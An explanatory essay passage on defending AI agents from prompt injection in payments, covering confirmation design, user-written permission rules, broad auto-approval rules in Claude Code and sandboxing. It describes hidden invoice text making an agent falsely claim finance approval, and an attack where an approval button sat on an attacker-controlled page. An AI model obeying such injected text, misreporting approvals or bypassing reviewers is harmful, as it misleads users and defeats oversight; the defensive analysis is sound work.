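The accounting service should write the confirmation from its own records. If the agent wrote it, the hidden text could make the agent add that the finance department had approved the change. The service also has to display the confirmation somewhere the agent can't click. In the attack on Claude Dispatch, the approval button was on a page that the attacker's script controlled.

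The user's approval should apply only to the account and amount on the screen. The service could turn it into a capability for that one payment, so that the agent can't get approval for one account and then pay another. Payments to accounts the user has paid before could go through without confirmation, within a limit. Users would then see confirmation requests rarely enough that they might read them.

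None of the approval studies tested a confirmation like this, so we don't know how many people it would stop. The phone call establishes that 8820 is the right account and 4471 the wrong one, which the confirmation can't do.

### Who writes the policy?

All these checks depend on a policy, but an agent is most useful for tasks that nobody has described in detail. A critic could say that authorising each action only moves the problem from the person who approves actions to the person who writes the rules.

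One group of 35 participants in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. The group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that judged every action separately. When the assistant asked about such an action, the rule-writers approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the results don't support the idea that people protect themselves better by writing rules.

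Developers' own rules are often too broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed something nearly as broad, such as any Python program. According to Anthropic, auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let the agent bypass the reviewer.

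Researchers haven't found a way to remove the burden either. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals designed to achieve some mix of little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that produces the same result every time. None fully achieves all three. Having a model interpret plain-language rules saves work but introduces mistakes. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the model that sorted tools into categories failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

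Still, moving the problem can make it easier. Someone who writes a payment rule in advance isn't reading the thief's invoice or in the middle of another job. The rule can also come from someone other than the user. For example, the developer of the accounting service can require confirmation for every payment to a new account without knowing why anyone will want to pay. That one rule covers invoices, refunds and any unforeseen task that ends in such a payment. Banks and shops already set similar rules for human staff.

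The reply is much weaker for a tool that can run any command, because the same command may be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting the files and services an agent can reach instead of trying to list its actions. For a vague request, such as diagnosing a slow computer, that means relying mostly on a sandbox and partly on a reviewer that will sometimes be wrong.
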